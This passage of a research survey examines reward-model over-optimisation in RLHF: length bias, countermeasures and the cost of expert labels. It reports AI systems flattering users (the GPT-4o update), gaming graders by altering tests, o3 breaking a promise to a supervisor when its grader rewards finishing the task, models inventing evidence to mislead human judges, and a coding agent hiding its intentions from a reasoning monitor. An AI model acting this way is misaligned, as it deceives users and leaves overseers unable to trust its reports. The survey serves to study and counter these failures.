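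Heavy-tailed rewards also make KL divergence an unreliable measure of over-optimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. For example, if the starting policy writes a particular output once in a million attempts and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points, a policy that writes it 1 per cent of the time gains about 100 points on average, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors, the high-reward policy may be no better than the starting policy.

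Existing reward models do not seem to give such extremely high scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for text written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed. The team then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best they found scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

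That result is puzzling because Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true score can rise without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that errors depend on quality, so that outputs that a reward model overrates tend to have features people dislike. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have heavier-tailed errors than the open ones. Dependence seems more likely, as it fits both the extremal reading and the biases that researchers have found in practice.

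### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of the improvement from RLHF comes simply from longer outputs. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations with two replies from a language model, one written under instructions to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

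To separate length from quality, they sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They then trained a second policy with PPO on a hand-built reward that depended on nothing except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO on the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
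| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A reward based only on answer length did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. The judges were language models prompted to imitate human annotators, and such judges may favour long answers, which could explain part of this result but not all of it. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length wrote answers of 118 tokens on average and won 56 per cent of its comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description. When they removed the penalty, the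 length-only policy won 53, 58 and 51 per cent of the time.

These were weak reward models by current standards. The one for WebGPT matched only 61.5 per cent of the labels in its test set, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. The labels favoured longer answers only slightly, so the reward model had learned to rely on length much more than the labels justified. The result is weak evidence about the best reward models of 2026, but it is easy to repeat the comparison between a learned reward and a formula for length. If the learned reward does no better than the formula, the designer has gained almost nothing from the preference pairs.

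### Agreement and formatting

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a language model to endorse what the user seems to believe, even when that belief is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how a modest bias among labelers can become a strong one in the policy.

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure flu, and the starting policy agrees 30 per cent of the time and corrects the user otherwise. If 62 per cent of labelers prefer the agreeable answer, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score 0.5 higher than the correction. The best policy again reweights each answer by exp(score/β), where β is now the weight of the KL penalty. The policy then agrees 54 per cent of the time with β at 0.5, and 98 per cent of the time with β at 0.1, although only 62 per cent of labelers preferred the agreeable answer.

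Sycophancy on a prompt increases exactly when the average of exp(score/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues conclude that if the starting policy never endorses the false belief, optimisation has nothing to amplify, so a policy that is already confident of the facts is fairly safe. They also conclude that a reward model that scores corrections higher on average may still produce sycophancy. As β shrinks, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, and a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can outweigh all the rest. Best-of-n behaves in much the same way as n grows. In their experiments, reward gaps between agreement and correction were common, and optimisation shifted the policy's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

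Sycophancy differs from the errors that Gao and colleagues measured because the reward model may be reproducing its labels faithfully. A larger reward model would learn the labelers' preference for agreement more accurately, and the policy would still agree too often. Fixing this requires changing the labels or correcting the reward afterwards.

There is less evidence on formatting. Wang and colleagues list it with verbosity, sycophancy, inflated politeness and an authoritative tone as surface features that remain when a reward model reduces many human criteria to one number. These features are easy for the policy to produce, often easier than a better answer. ArmoRM's weak result on RM-Bench, which tests reward models with misleading style, also suggests that surface features can influence the reward.

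### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Over-optimisation of this kind reached the public in April 2025 through an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

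The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, of the model's memory of earlier conversations and of more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", although many retellings blame the thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier, shorter explanation from OpenAI, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

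The signal that OpenAI singled out was based on users' thumbs-up ratings, not on a reward model trained on preference pairs. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, and it comes from the person the answer flatters rather than from a labeler following instructions. OpenAI does not describe its primary signal in detail, but that signal seems to have restrained the behaviour. The case is best understood as a problem of weighting. A developer who adds several learned rewards together has to decide how much each should count, just as the designer of a hand-built reward does, and a new term reduces the influence of the existing ones even if they are left unchanged.

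The checks before release missed the model's sycophancy for a related reason. OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but such trials rely on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they partly repeated the signal OpenAI had just trained on. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test and trial results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

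### Models that learn to please their grader

In all these cases the policy came to exploit the reward model's errors through trial and error. A more capable policy might represent what its grader rewards and aim for that directly, which would be close to adversarial Goodhart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and reports signs of it in OpenAI's o3 model. The study examined training for capabilities with an automatic grader for code, not preference reward models in particular.

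Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two cases by changing what a model had learned about each party. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards a certain programming style and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither style was better, so a consistent difference between the copies would show whose preference had more influence. The method usually gave the right answer for models that the team had deliberately trained to please one party.

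They applied it to four stages of a single o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew from the early stages to the late ones relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The balance among those three changed comparatively little.

Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then could finish its task only by using it.

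| Stage of training | Broke the promise after documents saying the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it after documents saying the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late model was the more honest of the two models when the documents said honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest than the other when they said it would not. A developer can infer little from such a model's good behaviour in a test without knowing what the model has learned about the test's grader.

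Learning to exploit a grader seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks in which they learned to pass by altering the tests. In the programming-style comparison, one of them shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

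The main evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and fine-tuning on invented documents may change a model in ways the team did not intend. It is also unclear whether a preference reward model would have the same effect as a code grader. A code grader applies much the same rule to every task, which may make it easier to learn about than the mixed judgements of many labelers. The closest evidence Højmark and colleagues cite is a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents describing what reward models prefer, and the model then acted in line with those preferences.

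## Limiting over-optimisation

Most countermeasures either keep the policy close to its starting point or make the reward model harder to exploit. A more expensive one corrects the reward model with new preference pairs while the policy trains. To decide how strongly to apply each one, the designer needs a measure of quality other than the reward.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

The standard countermeasure is the KL penalty, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues tested penalties of different strengths by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size. The strength of the penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as ending the run early would.

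The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the training settings the designer chooses. If it holds generally, the penalty is a convenient way to stop optimisation before it goes too far, but it does not raise the best gold score attainable at a given divergence. The designer still has to find the right penalty strength, as they would have to find the right time to stop training without a penalty.

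Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual penalty measures the wrong distance because it compares the probabilities of actions in each state, and small changes in action can add up to large changes in the states the policy reaches. In their version of the insulin simulator, the true objective is the patient's health and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the starting policy by the usual measure, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in how often the two policies reach each state, such as each glucose level.

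They also replace KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence* (χ²). KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so it reacts much more strongly to outputs that used to be very rare. They prove that the true reward has not fallen below that of the starting policy as long as

gain in proxy reward ≥ σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²,

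where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the starting policy and r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward there.

The earlier policy gains about 100 points by writing one very rare, overrated output 1 per cent of the time. Its KL divergence is only 0.08, so a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 subtracts less than 0.01 points. Its χ² divergence, however, is about 100. If the reward model is otherwise accurate and its other scores have a standard deviation of 1, the right-hand side of the formula is also about 100 points, which cancels the whole gain.

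The table shows the true reward in three simulators, with each penalty at the best strength found. Higher numbers (closer to zero) are better.

| Simulator | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
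| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In the insulin task, the new penalty recovered most of the possible improvement, while the usual one recovered none. In the pandemic simulator, policies trained with either penalty did far worse than one trained on the true reward, which is a risk of staying close to a mediocre starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to pick the best strength for each penalty, so the results overstate how well all the penalties would work without it. However, the new penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, so a designer who has to guess the strength is less likely to choose a bad one.

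The advantage mostly disappears for a chatbot that writes single answers. Users choose the prompts, so the policy cannot change which states it encounters, and the methods differ only in whether they use χ² or KL. A larger reward model gave the policy trained with the χ² penalty a score of 16.94 and the one trained with the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the starting policy and 9.16 for training with no penalty. The KL runs varied by 0.27, so the 0.13 difference between the penalties is too small to matter. Laidlaw and colleagues expect states to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

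### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models whose scores the designer combines. If the models make different errors, an output that one of them overrates will usually get an ordinary score from the others.

Suppose a hospital trains three reward models on the same doctors' comparisons. Only the first overrates summaries that repeat "the patient is stable". All three have learned to raise a summary's score for each follow-up appointment it lists.

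| Summary | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Repeats "the patient is stable" | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Lists ten follow-up appointments | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Averaging the scores ranks both bad summaries above the accurate one. Taking the lowest score catches the repetitive summary, because two models don't score it highly, but still ranks the summary with the ten appointments first. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement would not help with that summary either, since the models give it similar scores. A fourth model trained on the same comparisons probably wouldn't change this.

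Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these methods with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and in some experiments they reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, they found no over-optimisation up to 12,500 outputs per prompt when they took the lowest score or penalised disagreement between the models. The final gold score was up to about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 per cent higher when they were noisy. Taking the plain average did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

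With PPO, the two cautious ensemble methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced the policy's final performance. Building an ensemble also takes fairly little compute, since four or five copies were enough and each needed only fine-tuning. Larger reward models and more data brought further gains.

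In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy on new pairs. Yet two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, so they shared more errors.

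Ensembles worked better when their reward models came from different pretraining runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single large reward model beat the starting policy 85.3 per cent of the time, according to a still larger reward model. The figure rose to 87.3 per cent with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90 per cent with an ensemble from five. But few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times.

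Even these ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50 per cent, although only about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data had contained lists and labelers had not favoured them. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, probably because a summary that says less contains fewer errors. Eisenstein and colleagues think that all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data, where their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

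A later proof, in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), fits both sets of results. It shows that as an ensemble grows, optimising its average score leads towards the policy that is best for the members' expected score. That is also the best policy for the true reward if the members' errors are independent and average out to zero, but if they share a bias, the policy stays biased however many members the ensemble has. The deliberate labelling errors in Coste and colleagues' experiments were random, which may be one reason their ensembles did so well.

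The Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the differences between scores, so one model in an ensemble may score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than the others do. Its score is then never the lowest, so it has no effect on an ensemble that uses the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

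### Bounded rewards

Another approach keeps a single reward model but limits how much reward an output can earn. In *Preference As Reward* (PAR), which Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed, the policy receives

reward = σ(score of the policy's answer − score of a reference answer),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The reward is therefore the probability, according to the reward model, that a judge would prefer the policy's answer to the reference. An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.50, one that scores 1 point higher earns 0.73, and one that scores 3 points higher earns 0.95. Going from 3 points to 6 adds less than 0.05, so the policy has little to gain from extreme scores, where the reward model is least reliable. An answer that the reward model overrates by 10,000 points still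 cannot earn more than 1.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter language model with PPO and compared PAR with other methods. The length-adjusted win rates below are against the starting policy, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | After one pass through the prompts | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Reward model with length separated out (ODIN) | 0.0% | 69.0% |
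| Several reward models averaged into one (WARM) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Scores rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

(The last figure for PAR is lower than the one before it because Fu and colleagues chose the best checkpoints on a different set of prompts.)

At the end of training, PAR performed best and ordinary PPO had collapsed, but ordinary PPO was just as good at its best checkpoint. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does not raise peak performance. It keeps performance near the peak for longer, so the choice of when to stop training matters less. PAR also maintained its performance through two passes, unlike the next two best methods.

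ODIN shows the risk of fixing one known bias at a time. Its reward model learns separate scores for length and quality, and training uses only the quality score. The policy still ended up writing answers about four times as long as the starting policy's, and these answers lost every comparison.

The logistic function preserves the order of scores, so bounding the reward does not correct the reward model's ranking, and best-of-n would pick the same outputs. Some of the benefit may be specific to PPO, which trains a second network to predict future rewards and becomes unstable when rewards are very large. GRPO has no such network, and in the same setting it showed no reward hacking even with unbounded rewards.

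### Information bottlenecks

A reward model can also learn to ignore more of what it reads. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM, which first compresses each answer into a short list of numbers with some random noise added. It then calculates the score from this code alone. Training minimises

usual preference loss + β × (KL divergence between the code's distribution and a fixed normal distribution).

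If every answer produced the same normal distribution, the second term would be zero, but the code would contain no information about the answer. Each detail the network keeps increases this term, so it learns to keep only those that improve its label predictions enough to outweigh the increase.

Miao and colleagues noticed that answers GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model had codes far from those of the starting policy's answers. As a second countermeasure, they therefore penalised the policy according to this distance. They measured it with *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how much the codes normally vary in each direction. If each code were a single number, the distance would be how many standard deviations it lies from the average.

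The experiments tested both ideas on four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as judge. With Llama 2 on prompts that test helpfulness, the policy trained on InfoRM beat one trained on a standard reward model in 58.5 per cent of comparisons and lost in 13.9 per cent; the rest were ties. Against a policy trained on the lowest score from an ensemble, it won 44.0 per cent of comparisons and lost 17.7 per cent.

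On prompts that test harmlessness, InfoRM's results were weaker against a standard reward model with a KL penalty. InfoRM won by 34.9 to 28.4 per cent with Llama 2 but lost by 29.7 to 37.8 per cent with Qwen2.5. With the distance penalty added, it won with Qwen2.5 by 33.9 to 27.1 per cent.

InfoRM's bottleneck removes details that do not help predict the labels, but a misleading detail can predict them very well. If better discharge summaries usually mention more follow-up appointments, the bottleneck may keep the number of appointments because it helps predict the labels. The distance penalty might then penalise a summary with ten appointments, because the starting policy never wrote one. But it may also penalise a good summary in a style that the starting policy never used.

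### Joint training on pairs and ratings

Zhang and colleagues train a reward model on both preference pairs and separate ratings of qualities such as correctness. A single network predicts the reward score and the ratings from the same internal features, which must distinguish these qualities for the ratings to be accurate. The two datasets do not need to contain the same answers.

With 40,000 pairs and a 2-billion-parameter model, joint training raised the score's accuracy on RewardBench from 64.2 to 71.0 per cent. The pairs improved the ratings even more. When Zhang and colleagues ranked answers by a 7-billion-parameter model's ratings, accuracy rose from 66.0 to 79.9 per cent. Their 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM's 90.4 per cent with about 20,000 rated answers, whereas ArmoRM used 585,000.

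They then optimised policies against the reward models and scored the results with a gold reward model. Under PPO, the gold score rose and then fell with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the jointly trained one. The difference also appeared when the prompts came from a different source than the training pairs. However, the best-of-n tests went only as far as 405 outputs per prompt, a KL divergence of about 5, so they give little evidence about stronger optimisation.

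Training two separate reward models and averaging their results worked less well than joint training. With best-of-n, the average did worse than the ordinary reward model alone because the separate ratings model was too inaccurate. Joint training avoids that problem, but it still needs some rated answers and gives no extra protection to qualities that nobody rates. For example, a hospital that asks doctors to rate accuracy and completeness separately would also need to ask them whether answers recommend needless appointments.

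### Fresh labels from the current policy

The most direct remedy is to collect preference pairs for the unfamiliar outputs that the policy produces as it trains. The policy trains for a while, people compare its latest outputs, the reward model trains on the new pairs along with the old ones, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues used this method for their robots and Atari games.

The most useful pairs come from outputs in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model scores a summary with ten follow-up appointments at 2.4 and one with a single appointment at 1.1, which gives the first a 79 per cent chance of being preferred, but a doctor prefers the second. In training, this pair adjusts the difference between the scores about three times as strongly as a pair that the model already ranks correctly with 75 per cent confidence. New pairs can also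 correct an error shared by every reward model in an ensemble, which no method of combining their scores can do.

Repeated relabelling weakens the main attraction of a reward model, which is that people label once and the model then scores any number of outputs. Each round needs new comparisons, and reusing old pairs is no substitute. When Gao and colleagues trained reward models on the same comparisons four times instead of once, the gold score after optimisation did not change, while four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. In their experiments, reward models of every size did little better than guessing with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A model that is already trained may need fewer to correct a single fault, but the policy may exploit a different fault in the next round.

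New labels also cannot correct a bias in the judges, such as a preference for agreeable answers. It is unclear how far methods such as ensembles reduce the number of labelling rounds needed. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training the policy, and they leave open whether ensembles help as much when people keep adding labels during training.

### Detecting over-optimisation

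Training changes the policy in whatever way raises the reward, so the reward rises whether or not the outputs get better. In Fu and colleagues' run with ordinary PPO, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell almost to zero. The win rate began to fall when the average reward passed about 6, but that threshold applies only to their reward model, and nobody could have identified it from the reward curve alone.

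The most reliable check is a held-out human evaluation. The designer sets aside prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy trains on. At regular intervals, people who did not label the training pairs compare the current policy's answers to these prompts with the starting policy's, without knowing which is which. If the current policy's win rate stops rising, the designer stops training or goes back to an earlier version.

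Such evaluations need many comparisons because win rates vary by chance. Detecting a fall of 5 percentage points takes roughly 800 comparisons for each version of the policy, and detecting a fall of 2 points takes about 5,000. This is presumably why every language-model experiment described above used another model as the judge. A judge that shares the reward model's errors will miss the same exploits, so the evidence for these countermeasures is weaker than it appears.

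Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the same policies with a large reward model, trained on the same preference data as the reward model used to train them, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. They found more reward hacking with PaLM 2. A designer who cannot afford human judges at every stage should at least evaluate policies with a model trained on different data.

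Human judges also need to be asked the right question. In its user trials of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI in effect asked whether people liked the answers, and so missed the model's flattery. Doctors comparing discharge summaries should check each statement against the patient's record, as well as say which summary they prefer.

Signals that are easier to collect than human evaluations can warn of over-optimisation between those evaluations. KL divergence is a poor signal because a policy can adopt a flattering tone while hardly changing the total divergence, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is more informative. When Coste and colleagues optimised the average of five reward models trained on noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores grew about 2.5 times. Miao and colleagues count outliers, which are answers whose codes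 are so far from the starting policy's that fewer than 1 per cent of that policy's own answers should be as far away. Wang and colleagues also describe a stress test that alters either the formatting or the meaning of an answer. If the score changes more when the formatting is altered, the policy is probably exploiting the formatting.

These signals become less reliable if the designer adds them to the reward, because the policy then learns to satisfy them too. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a language model monitored a coding agent's written reasoning. This monitor detected reward hacking better than one that saw only the agent's actions. But when training also rewarded the agent for satisfying the monitor, it learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and kept hacking the reward.

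## What expert labels cost and how much they buy

A designer can estimate the cost of a set of preference pairs as

pairs × labels per pair × hours per label × hourly rate + training + quality control.

Suppose a hospital wants 10,000 labelled pairs of discharge summaries, and a doctor who charges $150 an hour needs six minutes to compare each pair. The comparisons take 1,000 hours and cost $150,000, or $15 per label. If three doctors judge every pair, the cost rises to $450,000. Real projects from 2025 and 2026 differ widely from these assumed figures.

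### Time and pay

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers compared legal documents written by a language model, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. Pairs with no documents in common would probably take longer, because each lawyer compared the same three documents in all three combinations and did not have to read two new documents each time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question.

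Pay varies even more, and it depends on the country and the employer as well as the profession. Physicians in Bangladesh earned 360 to 450 taka an hour, roughly $3 to $4, for writing and rating medical answers for *BanTMedQA* (2026). *ClinAlign* (2026) paid physicians $24 an hour, and *ORCA* (2026) paid the same to data scientists with five to ten years of experience for translating and checking code. Korean legal experts earned about $30 an hour for *KoBLEX* (2025). Physicians who compared medical AI systems for *MedSonor* (2026) earned 1,000 yuan for an hour and a half, or about $95 an hour. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered experts in mathematics and other subjects $250 an hour. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour and that of lawyers from large law firms at $1,000 an hour, but much of this work was unpaid.

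The table combines these times and rates to price 10,000 pairs.

| Minutes per label | Hourly rate | One label per pair | Three labels per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (assumed) | $150 (assumed) | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| 7 | $24 | $28,000 | $84,000 |
| 1.92 | $125 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| 7 | $250 | $291,000 | $873,000 |
| 1.92 | $1,000 | $320,000 | $960,000 |

Training and quality control add to the cost of expert labels. For *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), which collected detailed video descriptions, training the annotators was the largest single cost, ahead of the annotation itself. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calculates how many of an annotator's labels an expert must check to tell careful work from careless work. On three of four preference datasets, the number was between 100 and 500. At $15 a check, that is $1,500 to $7,500 per annotator. If 20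 doctors label 500 pairs each, checking 500 labels per doctor means repeating every comparison.

Larger buyers usually go through a data vendor. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. A typical contract runs six weeks, and buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches because their quality is poor. He thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model.

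### What real projects bought

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected 40,476 pairs for the chipmaker NVIDIA. People who had worked in software engineering labelled the pairs about code, and people with relevant degrees labelled 4,918 pairs about science and mathematics. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of public reward models. People verified part of the data for these models, and the rest was curated automatically.

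| Project | Field | Pairs | Labels per pair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Medicine | 7,034 | 3 | $15,173, including work on grading criteria |
| Yang and colleagues | Law | 1,530 comparisons | Varies | $48,500 in estimated value, including 1,539 scores against criteria |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, code only | Software | 8,857 | 3 to 5 | Not published |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, human-verified part | General | Under 500,000 | Not published | $0.10 to $0.70 per pair |

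The medical project cost only about $2.16 per pair. Its physicians worked 632 hours in total. If that total includes all their work, they spent less than five and a half minutes of combined time on each pair, during which three of them compared the answers and at least two reviewed a list of criteria. A hospital should not count on its physicians working that fast.

The best reward model trained on the NVIDIA data scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench, about 10 points above the previous best result. This result does not show how much the specialists contributed, because nearly half the pairs were general and the reward model started from a language model with 70 billion parameters.

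### Why expertise matters

People who lack the knowledge or time to check an answer have to judge it partly by how it looks, and a policy trained on their judgements can learn to make its answers look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with two 7-billion-parameter language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when their verdicts were correct.

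After the models were trained, people accepted 6 to 9 percentage points more of their answers and 14 points more of their programs, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. In one of the two question-answering experiments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points. The question-answering model had learned to invent evidence or pick it selectively. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the few simple tests people tended to run, even when they failed others.

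The programming judges studied computer science or electronic engineering and could run the code, so some expertise is not enough if the judge is in a hurry. The programming reward was a rule that imitated hurried judges by giving a point for passing the two simplest tests, not a reward model. A hospital that cuts the time per comparison from six minutes to two may get labels that favor fluent summaries over accurate ones.

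On ordinary medical questions, experts may agree with each other only modestly more often than they agree with other people. Lyu and colleagues asked three physicians to relabel each of a set of pairs that chatbot users had already labelled. The physicians matched the user's choice 60 to 64 per cent of the time. All three physicians agreed on 55.2 per cent of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70 per cent of the time. A second physician was therefore only 6 to 10 points more likely than a user to match the first. The gap could be much larger for answers with serious mistakes that are hard to spot.

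### When experts disagree

Expert agreement of 70 per cent is no higher than the agreement among InstructGPT's contractors, and other studies of experts found less. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2 per cent of the time, although they generally saw different versions of the documents. The physicians in *MedSonor* agreed on 59.6 per cent of shared comparisons, with ties counted as a separate answer.

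Experts agree more when they judge whether something is wrong. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), pairs of physicians agreed 84.7 per cent of the time on whether a step in a chain of medical reasoning contained an error. But both physicians in each pair started from the same suggested labels, which probably raised the figure.

Very high agreement figures usually describe data after cleaning. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The team collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used a similar method and also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, which helped raise its kappa for helpfulness to 0.706. Such cleaning removes careless labels, but it also removes cases where competent experts disagree, and the buyer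 still pays for the discarded labels.

The usual remedy for wrong labels is a majority vote among experts. Suppose every pair has a right answer, all pairs are equally hard and experts make independent mistakes. If two experts agree 70 per cent of the time, each is right about 82 per cent of the time. A majority of three is right about 91 per cent of the time, so tripling the labelling cost roughly halves the share of wrong labels.

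A designer can get the same result for less by calling in the third expert only when the first two disagree. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) used a similar method for most of its items, with two physicians rating each one and another joining when they did not produce a majority. If the first two experts agree on 70 per cent of pairs, the designer needs an average of 2.3 labels per pair instead of three, and the hospital's cost falls from $450,000 to $345,000.

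Training on all the labels instead of only the majority choice preserves information about how much the doctors disagreed. The reward model then learns a smaller score difference for a pair that split them two to one than for a pair on which they all agreed.

Clearer instructions can also prevent disagreement. Experts working on *Multimodal RewardBench* agreed more often once the team told them to focus on major errors and omissions. A hospital could likewise tell its doctors that naming the wrong drug is worse than any flaw in style.

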